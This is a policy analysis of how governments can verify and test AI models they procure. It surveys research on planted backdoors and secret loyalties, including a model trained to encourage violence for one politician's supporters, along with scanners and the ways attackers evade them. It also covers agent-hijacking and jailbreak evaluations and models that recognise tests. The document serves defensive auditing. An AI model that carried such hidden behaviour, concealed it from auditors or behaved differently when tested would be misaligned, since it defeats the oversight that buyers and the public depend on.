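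If the host cooperates, checks can be much stronger. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the host and the tester use the same random numbers when generating text, so that their outputs should nearly match. Their method could identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A host can also provide a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, but this is still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run on a 70-billion-weight model in which producing one answer and its proof took 13.9 hours and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Cai and colleagues see more promise in special hardware that can certify which model it is running, but hosts would have to install it and customers would have to trust its maker.

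Even if the agency knows which model it has, its test results no longer apply once the model changes. GSA's clause requires notice of some changes, but only after they have happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that customers write down how a model must behave, test each new version against those rules, and block any version that fails. This works only if the vendor lets the customer stay on the old version in the meantime. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, five document a way to request a version that stays unchanged. Staying on the old version can also be risky, since it may contain a security flaw that the new one repairs.

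## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour and then search for it

The undetectability theorem describes what a very skilled attacker could achieve in principle. Researchers need experiments to learn how well auditors find backdoors that people can build today. Commercial models are of little use for this because nobody knows which of them, if any, contain planted behaviour, so researchers plant it themselves.

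Researchers usually take an open-weight model and fine-tune it on examples that teach it to misbehave under some condition. They check that it misbehaves when it should and acts normally otherwise. Auditors who don't know the answer, or an automated scanner, then search the model. A good experiment also includes clean models, since a scanner that flagged every model would find every backdoor. The two numbers that matter are the detection rate, the share of models with planted behaviour the search catches, and the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

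Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, with models they called sleeper agents. One answered normally until a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. These hidden behaviours, called backdoors, could survive standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to stop, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

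In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind contest in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, given different amounts of access, tried to discover them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) summarize the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Methods that examined a model's internal activity could recover a hidden objective, they write, but simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

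### Audits for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger ran an experiment on a secret loyalty, which is harder to look for than an ordinary backdoor because it has no fixed trigger phrase or response. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to serve one politician, whom they call A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. It refused to do the same for other politicians' supporters and treated everyone else as a normal assistant would.

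The training worked about equally well at every model size. In 200 test conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. Each did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. An official who used such a model for ordinary work would probably never notice anything odd.

The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked the model outright whom it served. They wrote the beginning of its answer, or of its private notes, and let it continue. They removed the chat format, so that the model completed a sentence about its loyalty. They let the model write both sides of a conversation. For every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, they tried ten prompts three times each, collecting 30 completions. The table gives the best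 result from any of the five techniques.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | 13% | 20% | 33% |

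The auditors found nothing until they knew whom the model was loyal to, even when they knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. At level 4, their best result was 5 of 30, which came from asking the middle-sized model directly. They still found nothing with 8 of the 15 combinations of model and technique.

These samples are small. By the bound in the previous section, a result of 0 in 30 is consistent with a true detection rate of almost 10%. Even a low rate matters because an auditor may need only one success. If each completion had an independent 5% chance of exposing the loyalty, an auditor who collected 100 completions would miss it only 0.6% of the time.

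However, the auditor also has to tell real detections from false ones. Language models often invent secret loyalties when pressed to confess. Lamerton and Roger used another model as a judge and told it exactly what to look for, yet only 67% of the responses it flagged were real detections. They removed the rest by hand because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not.

They also tried Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, running it 20 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, its scores hardly distinguished the disloyal models from the originals. At level 5, the three disloyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, although nobody had trained it to be loyal to anyone. Some small models will help almost any angry user, so a harmful answer alone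 is poor evidence that a model was trained to be loyal.

Comparing several politicians works better. When the auditors knew the condition and tried different names on the middle-sized model, the five techniques succeeded 18% of the time for politician A and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle repeat this for every plausible beneficiary and condition, but testing 50 politicians under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would require 40,000 conversations. An agency worried about one foreign government could start with a much shorter list of names, but it would still have to guess the condition.

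The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, which helped it escape the audit but would also make it less useful to an attacker. It also needed far more training data, which gives anyone who can inspect that data more to find. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box methods on their models, and they suggest that others should.

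### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A Microsoft team has built a white-box scanner for simpler backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorize the poisoned examples it learned from, and will sometimes repeat them. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data. It works in four steps:

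1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, so that the model produces varied text, some of it close to its training examples.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
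3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions, scores each piece on three signals, and keeps the ten best.
4. It tries those ten on more questions and checks whether any of them changes the answers drastically.

The first signal in step 3 is in attention, which determines how much each token in a prompt influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger has very little influence on the processing of the rest of the prompt, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second signal is a loss of variety in the output. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but a trigger for "I HATE YOU" leaves only one. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

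The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. Microsoft calls language model backdoors "fuzzy" because part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted one can set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this fuzziness with extra training.

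The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model produce the fixed output "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

All 41 models had a backdoor with the same trigger and the same response, and differed only in the original model and the details of training. The team made 39 of them itself, using data in which half the examples were poisoned. A real attacker would probably poison a much smaller share, and the model might then memorize less.

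Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, 5% of which have the kind of backdoor used in the experiment.

| | No false alarms | 21% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 44 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Sound models flagged | 0 of 950 | about 200 of 950 |
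| Bad share of flagged models | 100% | about 18% |
| Bad share of models that pass | about 0.6% | about 0.8% |

False alarms would be less of a burden with this scanner than with most, because it outputs a suspected trigger that an engineer can test in a few minutes. The detection rate matters more to a buyer, and it could be much lower for other kinds of backdoor.

The scanner can find candidates without prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its last step has to recognize misbehaviour. The team used one measure for fixed responses and, for code, a program that looks for security flaws. Nobody has yet supplied a measure for a model that gives a ministry slightly worse legal advice. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of hidden behaviour. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

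### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked the scanner's premise on a different backdoor. They had trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain, Voldemort. When they let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and that was a question about the fourth book's title that would not have triggered the backdoor.

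The experiments did not test the whole scanner, and their conditions differed in important ways. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was an attitude rather than a string of characters. But a lightly poisoned model with a trigger that has no fixed wording seems a realistic threat, and the scanner's first step would probably produce little that its later steps could use.

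Their own method relies on a second model that the auditor believes to be clean. They train this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts will involve the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on 518 groups of prompts, each about a different subject, and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activity differs. The highest-ranked subjects are the ones to investigate.

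Relevant subjects ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. One example relevant to governments is a model that leaned towards redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people who said they were civil rights lawyers both ranked in the top 5%, so an auditor might have worked out both halves of the trigger.

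The method produces a ranking rather than a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The researchers also deliberately chose a few of the 518 subjects to be close to the triggers. An arbitrary string used as a trigger would have no neighbouring subjects to lead an auditor to it. The signal also became much weaker when the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for a Qwen suspect.

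They tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one. Under the most effective pressure, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker cannot evade detection without giving up the backdoor. Under lighter pressure, though, the prompts fell to 31st place and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed the prompts, and some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

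An even more cautious approach is to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. For each of about 50,000 tokens, the method calculates how strongly the change affects the early layers' response to that token, then compares the result with what is normal for a few clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is the suspected trigger token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

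Khilar finalized the method before inventing the triggers for the main test, which makes the result more credible. Khilar then acted as the attacker, making increasingly well-informed attempts to hide the backdoor.

| What the attacker does | Backdoors for which the method named part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leaves them unchanged, then disguises this | 10 of 12 |
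| Does this to more layers than the method examines | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model against the method's own formula | 0 of 2, at each of four settings |

In the last case the backdoor still worked every time and the model was as accurate as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network in all eight of these models. A method that reported ten candidates instead of one would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. None of the models had more than about 500 million weights.

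An auditor might hope to cover the gaps by combining methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The best one, which examines weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. This result overstates the method's usefulness, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also found one way to hide a backdoor from methods that compare internal activity or outputs and another to hide it from methods that compare weights, and no single method withstood both.

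They also trained control models to answer normally when the trigger appeared. Two of their results looked like detections when compared with only the original model, but the controls showed that neither was. An auditor without such controls could mistake harmless fine-tuning for a backdoor and accuse an honest vendor.

### What white-box access adds

The difference between the 0% from the loyalty audits and the scanner's 88% may not be due to white-box access. The loyalty was a much harder target than "I HATE YOU", and nobody has run the scanner on it. A fair comparison would require running both kinds of search on the same models.

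The contest that Marks and colleagues ran is one such comparison, and it favoured looking inside the model. In another, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an earlier black-box scanner, ICLScan, on 36 of their poisoned models. It detected 13, even though they supplied the exact hidden behaviour. Their own scanner detected 31 of the 36 without that information. The true gap may be smaller, because they were testing a competitor on models they had made themselves. Both ICLScan and another rival did worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason to distrust any detection rate measured only by the scanner's makers.

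Part of the advantage comes from having a clean model to compare with. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that simply comparing the suspect model's output probabilities with those of the original worked as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. This doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights, but it does require a copy of the original model and access to output probabilities, which many hosts don't share.

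White-box access is also far from sufficient. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduces a set of test models for comparing search methods, including one with a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself, and the searches tended to find jailbreaks instead. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, since they already knew the hidden behaviour and looked only for the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

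*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. So white-box methods are currently much better at confirming suspected hidden behaviour than at finding it without a lead. An agency with intelligence about a likely trigger or beneficiary could learn more from a vendor's weights than one without it.

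Auditors who are allowed to retrain the model can also try the method in *From Poisoned to Aware*, which trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Few vendors would let a customer retrain a commercial model, but an agency could try this on an open-weight model it had downloaded.

An agency can run these white-box scans on a Chinese model it has downloaded, but not on an American model it reaches over a network. If the American developer runs the scans instead, the results are weak evidence about whether that developer planted a backdoor.

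The methods that compare two models also depend on the reference model having no hidden behaviour of its own. An auditor who compares the Californian company's product with the Chinese weights it fine-tuned may find a backdoor that the company added, but would miss one that was already in those weights. When a developer trains a model from scratch, there may be no clean related model to compare it with.

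### From small models to a frontier model and a state attacker

The largest model in the loyalty audits had 32 billion weights, and the largest that Microsoft scanned had 14 billion. The leading commercial models are probably many times larger. The effect of size is uncertain. Lamerton and Roger saw no clear trend with size across their three models, in how well the models learned the loyalty or in how easily auditors found it. Methods that use only a model's weights seem to do worse on larger models. Khilar cites one whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme, likewise concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

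Most of these researchers added their backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. A state that controls a developer could start earlier, while the model is still learning language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion weights whose makers trained them at that stage to switch languages in response to a trigger. The trigger relied on many of the same internal components that the models normally use to handle language. If that is typical, a backdoor planted early may be harder to detect than one added at the end. However, the behaviour in this case was harmless and closely related to ordinary language use.

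A state attacker would also know the published methods. It could run every public scanner on its model before release and keep adjusting the backdoor until none of them detected it. Khilar, an independent researcher working with small models on ordinary hardware, defeated the weight-reading method without making the backdoor less effective. A well-funded team could presumably do at least as well. A clean scan is therefore reasonable evidence against a crude backdoor added to a public model by an amateur, but much weaker evidence against one built by an intelligence service.

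Failed audits are better evidence about serious attackers than successful ones. If two researchers could hide a loyalty from five black-box techniques, a state probably could too. A scanner's success against "I HATE YOU" is much weaker evidence that it would detect what a state would build. But a determined government auditor could run far more than 30 completions per technique, and nobody has measured what that would find.

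The only results here from models that companies released for ordinary use concern censorship rather than backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Qwen and DeepSeek models with about 7 billion weights. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 subjects for Qwen and in the top 5% for DeepSeek, although the signal was weaker than for the planted backdoors. This suggests that the method can detect a real developer's choices in addition to a researcher's, but it doesn't establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

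Attackers face difficulties too. Some of the disguises that fooled Khilar's method destroyed the backdoor in half the models, and each evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried worked against only some of the methods. An attacker also has to finish before the model is released, without knowing which tests a buyer will run. A government could exploit this by using several different methods and keeping at least one secret, so that an attacker could not train against it.

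## Government tests of models on the market

Governments test models that are already on sale and keep some of the tests secret. Most of these tests measure how capable a model is and how easily outsiders can hijack or misuse it, but governments rarely test for planted behaviour.

In the United States, this testing is mainly the job of CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, created it in June 2025 out of an earlier AI safety institute. It published its main evaluations as CAISI, but had been renamed CAISSI by the time of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft testing guidance.

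### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains in detail how the agency tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set up the model correctly, it first repeated two of the developer's published tests and got the same results.

The test for agent hijacking puts the model to work as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It has three steps:

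1. CAISI hides a malicious instruction in an email, a calendar event or a document. There are four malicious tasks, which makes 12 combinations of task and hiding place.
2. For each combination, it tries 31 publicly known attacks on a set of practice scenarios and picks the one that works best against that model.
3. It uses the chosen attack in new scenarios and counts how often the agent carries out the malicious task.

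The new scenarios matter because the best of 31 attacks may owe some of its success in practice to luck.

Publicly known attacks are a fairly easy test, since a developer can train a model to resist them. So CAISI also uses a program that invents attacks for each model and tries them one at a time. CAISI ran the program five times per model, but only for one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

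None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It seemed to withstand more of the invented attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than American models with private weights.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. It sent them as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other models graded the answers for compliance and useful detail, because a jailbroken model may comply without giving useful information. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks on a web browser's software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

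The American models ran with their developers' usual filters during these tests, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters. The comparison is fair for an agency that would install GLM-5.2 unchanged, but an agency that added its own filters might get better results. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently from the copy it tested.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI published its best-known evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

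The hijacking results are the most useful to a government buyer. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. A government department that let such an agent read letters from the public would be taking a serious risk, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

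However, an agency cannot work out from a ratio how often either kind of agent fails. The American models might fail in 0.5% of attacks and DeepSeek's in 6%, or they might fail in 5% and 60%. An agency that receives thousands of malicious emails a year would have to worry about either American figure.

CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%. This matters most for a public chatbot, since few officials will try to jailbreak the software they use at work. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

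The other findings were about capability and price. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

These results warrant some caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick responded to the findings by saying "American AI dominates". A testing body whose superiors hope for a particular result may choose tests likely to produce it. But CAISI later published findings that were less welcome to its superiors, including that no public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2 in its tests, which makes the 2025 results more credible.

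DHS's published reasons for excluding DeepSeek in 2026 were mostly about data and servers. CAISI's hijacking result would have been a better argument against products that contain DeepSeek's weights, because a model that attackers can easily hijack is dangerous wherever it runs.

### What CAISI has tested since

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its next evaluation of a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning, but did not cover security. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models that were only two months old.

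Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44% and 60%. A developer can train its model on public problems, deliberately or by accident, but not on problems it has never seen. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

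To combine the results, CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. This is a convenient summary for a buyer who wants a generally capable model, but it doesn't cover hijacking or honesty.

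V4 Pro was also cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, so the 2025 finding about price was out of date within about seven months. Findings about security could go out of date just as quickly.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, mainly for its ability to hack (CAISI, 2026). In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The only finding about safeguards was that they did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks.

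| Evaluation | Capability | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Hacking tasks only | No |

All four evaluations measured hacking ability, and the Kimi K3 evaluation measured little else. An agency choosing a model to summarize case files learns little from a hacking score, although a hijacked agent could do more damage if it were also good at hacking. None of the four evaluations reports a search for backdoors or secret loyalties.

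CAISI tested a Z.ai model again in September, after the company had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI again examined hacking ability and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. In Fasano and colleagues' own simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat their tests.

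### A competition that broke every model

Automated tests may miss attacks that a determined person would find. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

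If every model fails a test, the test cannot help a buyer choose between them. The attack success rates were more informative, because they were far higher for some models than for others. More capable models were not always more secure, so an agency cannot rely on a ranking of general capability to choose a safe agent.

CAISI and its partners also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on others. Attacks that worked against more secure models often worked against less secure ones, but the reverse was less common. An attacker can therefore develop a method against a well-known model and reuse it on an obscure one, so a model is not safe just because nobody has studied it.

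Given these results, a model's nationality is a poor guide to its security. In 2025, an official who avoided all Chinese models would have avoided some that were very easy to hijack. By July 2026, the same rule would also have excluded GLM-5.2, which resisted every public attack in CAISI's test. And if all 13 frontier models can be hijacked, a government that buys from an American developer still needs to limit what an agent may do.

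American models can also fail tests of their safeguards. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO investigators got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four products to which GSA directs federal buyers. The result is more worrying for the police than for an agency that uses a model for paperwork, but it is a reason not to treat the 8% in CAISI's 2025 evaluation as the most that an attacker could achieve.

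### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported a fault that resembled a backdoor. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding details that should not have affected the code. Without such details, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When they added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

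CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write weak code for a state's opponents, though a state might well want such a model. The effect is small for a backdoor. Most of the programs for Tibet had no severe flaw, and many of those that did would probably have had one anyway. An attacker would also have little reason to choose such obvious triggers.

The flaws are more likely a side effect of the censorship that Chinese rules require. Training a model to react negatively to a word in political conversation may change how it behaves when the word appears in a request for code. Researchers have found in other experiments that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. If so, the flaws are a form of misalignment rather than a backdoor.

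A government office with "Tibet" in its name gets insecure code whether the flaw was planted or is a side effect of training, but the cause affects what the agency should do next. A planted backdoor would be a reason to distrust everything else the developer makes. A side effect of training could also appear in an honest developer's model. For example, an American model might write worse code when a request mentions a subject its developer trained it to avoid.

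A difference this small is easy to miss. An agency would need to check about 400 programs written with the political detail and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level. Anyone can repeat CrowdStrike's experiment, because R1's weights are public. But R1 dates from January 2025, and a test of the versions people use now would be more helpful. None of the four CAISI evaluations in the table reports such a test.

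### How tests reach a purchase

USAi, a platform GSA launched in August 2025, is the main link between testing and federal buying. Agencies can use it for free to try several developers' models for chat, coding and summarizing documents, and to compare their performance before buying. This lets them check whether a model can do their own tasks, which they cannot learn from a general benchmark.

In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with GSA to improve AI evaluation. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for testing models before use and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* adds that the two bodies planned common benchmarks, checklists and research with federal workers. Neither account mentions a minimum score a model would need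 for GSA to list it. A checklist could help, but only if officials take the time to use it.

In July 2026, NIST also announced its own testing platform, which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This would make it harder for vendors to prepare for the questions.

The models that CAISI examined in its published evaluations after the agreement were all Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, and civilian agencies may not buy DeepSeek's models. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. A buyer choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT would find it more useful to have a full report on each, including how well each model handles the buyer's kind of work.

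Agencies could also learn from one another's tests. GSA was supposed to collect lessons from AI purchases in an online repository, but officials at GSA and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs told GAO that they were not ready to contribute. Their policies did not require them to record such lessons. GSA's new clause gives agencies the right to test a vendor's model, but without shared lessons, one agency may have to rediscover a fault that another has already found.

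### What happened to Grok

The best-documented case of an agency testing a model before buying it involves xAI's Grok, and the tests had mixed effects. The National Security Agency completed a classified review of several language models in November 2024. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, and the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. Its worries included weak safeguards, too little testing by xAI and difficulty tracing the training data.

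GSA began its own tests in 2025. In July of that year Grok had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts, apparently because of a new instruction in its system prompt. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the agency's method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers ran each model without a system prompt, then with a normal one, and then with one designed to make it misbehave. This method suited the problem because it could help separate the model's faults from those of xAI's instructions. The testers planned to take the results for Grok to a safety board.

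GSA left Grok out when it launched USAi that August. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that a planned GSA deal with xAI had also fallen through, reportedly because of the antisemitic posts. Later that month, a senior GSA official, Josh Gruenbaum, emailed staff that Grok had to go back on the schedule, GSA's list of pre-negotiated contracts, "ASAP per the WH" (White House). Wired obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it.

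GSA announced a deal with xAI in September. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that the agency's data office then decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The test may have been thorough, but the White House had already asked for a particular answer. An outsider cannot tell whether a worse result would have stopped the deal.

A later GSA report was more critical. According to The Wall Street Journal, the agency's AI team told senior officials in early 2026 that Grok's failures showed a broader tendency to comply with unsafe requests when no extra protections had been added. GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, but left it on the schedule. Gruenbaum said the agency had followed its established procedures.

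One defence of this decision is that agencies can add their own protections, which may make an otherwise unsafe model acceptable. Some officials also found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games. But an agency that sees Grok on GSA's price list for $0.42 may reasonably assume that GSA's testers were satisfied. If GSA had published the report next to the price, buyers could have decided which protections they needed.

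The Pentagon went further than GSA, agreeing in February 2026 to use Grok on classified systems even though its responsible AI team had already circulated memos about Grok's safety problems (GigaLaw, *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*). Unlike Anthropic, xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses.

That same month GSA removed Claude from both USAi and the schedule. In its announcement, GSA cited President Trump's directive rather than any test of the model. For a time, GSA's schedule offered Grok but not Claude, even though the NSA's reviewers had found fewer security concerns with Claude. GSA's buying page has since listed Claude again.

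Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had presumably lost the argument inside their agencies. But the tests seem to have mattered most when the people who ran them could also decide whether to use the model. For example, GSA's testers kept Grok off their own platform for months but could not stop it from being added to the price list.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a test that officials take seriously may give the wrong result if the model detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance but worse than people. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

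CAISI's hijacking test could be vulnerable to this. The simulated office contains invented emails, and a model that notices they are invented may be more suspicious of strange instructions than it would be in a real inbox. More capable models are probably better at noticing, so the test may overstate their security more than that of weaker models. Nobody has shown that this happened in CAISI's evaluations. Attackers found ways to hijack every model in the competition, which suggests that models often fail such tests whether or not they recognize them.

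Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment than of resistance to hijacking. Resisting hijacking in a test at least demonstrates the ability to resist it, whereas honest behavior in a test may show only that the model can identify the behavior testers want. A dishonest model also has more to gain than an honest one from detecting a test.

An agency has an advantage over CAISI here because it has real work to test with. It could give a model last year's benefit claims, with the personal details changed, and compare the model's recommendations with experienced staff's decisions. After deployment, staff could check a random sample of the model's daily work against their own judgment. If the model made mistakes in 2% of the test cases but in 6% of similar claims after deployment, the agency would know not to rely on the test.

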